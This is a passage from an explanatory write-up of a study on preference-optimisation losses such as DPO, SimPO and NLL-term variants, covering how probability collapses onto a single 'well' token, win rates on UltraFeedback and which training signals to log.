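With offset control, the largest share of the released probability went to an ordinary token such as a full stop, and the models ranked pairs almost as well as before. The NLL term, N-DPO and DPO-Positive left 71% to 81% of the released probability on a single rare token.

The NLL run still had only 2% degenerate samples, fewer than the Llama-2 run with the full remedy. Li and colleagues explain that when an NLL term prevents an immediate collapse, the well moves to positions after the desired answer, where the term has no effect. Users could see its effects only if the model missed its EOS token, so the endings still need attention even with an NLL term.

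Results on UltraFeedback also suggest that the NLL term accounts for most of the visible quality. These Llama-2-7B runs all trained on lists of four responses:

| Method | Wins over the base model |
|---|---|
| Full remedy, NLL weight 1.0 | 65% |
| NLL term only, weight 1.0 | 64% |
| Full remedy, NLL weight 0.1 | 52% |
| Centring only | 20% |
| Centring and loudness penalty | 17% |

DPO had a win rate of 66% to 68% without any remedy, so offset control makes most sense when a team has a particular reason to use a loss despite its high demand. For example, a team might choose a loss that ranks whole lists because it also teaches the model the order among the rejected answers.

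At six times the original budget, keeping probability from going to one place tended to send it to another. On the two OLMo models, adding the norm penalty to the loudness penalty removed the well, but about half of the released probability went to punctuation and premature end-of-text tokens. A program that expects complete JSON would probably fail on such outputs. A further penalty on the residual fixed this in OLMo-3, but in OLMo-2 the probability moved to families of related words and very rare tokens.

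### What to log during training

A team can easily measure the offset by running about 80 rejected responses through the starting model and the current one, averaging the difference between their final hidden states, and multiplying the result by $W$. The largest entries correspond to the tokens whose logits are rising across all contexts.

In seven of nine lineages with a snapshot every 50 steps, the token that became the well was already among the eight largest entries beforehand, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. Li and colleagues identified these warnings only after the runs had finished. At least seven of the eight tokens on such a list never become the well, so the list has to be read together with the dose. The offset's length is a weak signal by itself, since one SimPO run reached a length of 114 without a well, while the collapsing run on the same data had a length of 84.

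Ranking accuracy is a misleading guide to when to stop training. Across 17 runs of Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked held-out pairs best tended to write the worst answers, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and wins. Much of this correlation reflects differences between losses, so it doesn't mean that better ranking always harms a model. No single preference margin works as a stopping point for every model either, because one token began to take over at margins of 13 to 27 nats in OLMo-3 and 44 to 59 nats in OLMo-2.

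Besides the offset, the log should include the average log-probabilities of held-out chosen and rejected responses, the starting model's log-probability of fresh samples, and the results of the output tests. A takeover can happen in as few as 100 steps, so a check at the end of each pass through the data may come too late.

The study's limits affect how far these signals generalise. The study covers two datasets, and most runs started from base models instead of SFT models. Li and colleagues repeated only the main settings with two further random seeds. They chose the penalty strengths using the driving data and did not measure how many outputs parse.

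The last gap matters because a format can break long before a well forms. Suppose the closing brace has a probability of 0.99 and a comma has 0.01. The brace leads by 4.6 nats, not 20, so a shift of 4.3 nats in the comma's favour would raise its probability to 43%. In the SimPO run from the SFT model, the largest increase for any token was about that size, but it fell on rare fragments that had no chance of being chosen. For structured output, the dose is therefore worth computing separately at brackets, line breaks and endings, for the wrong tokens that already have a non-negligible probability there.
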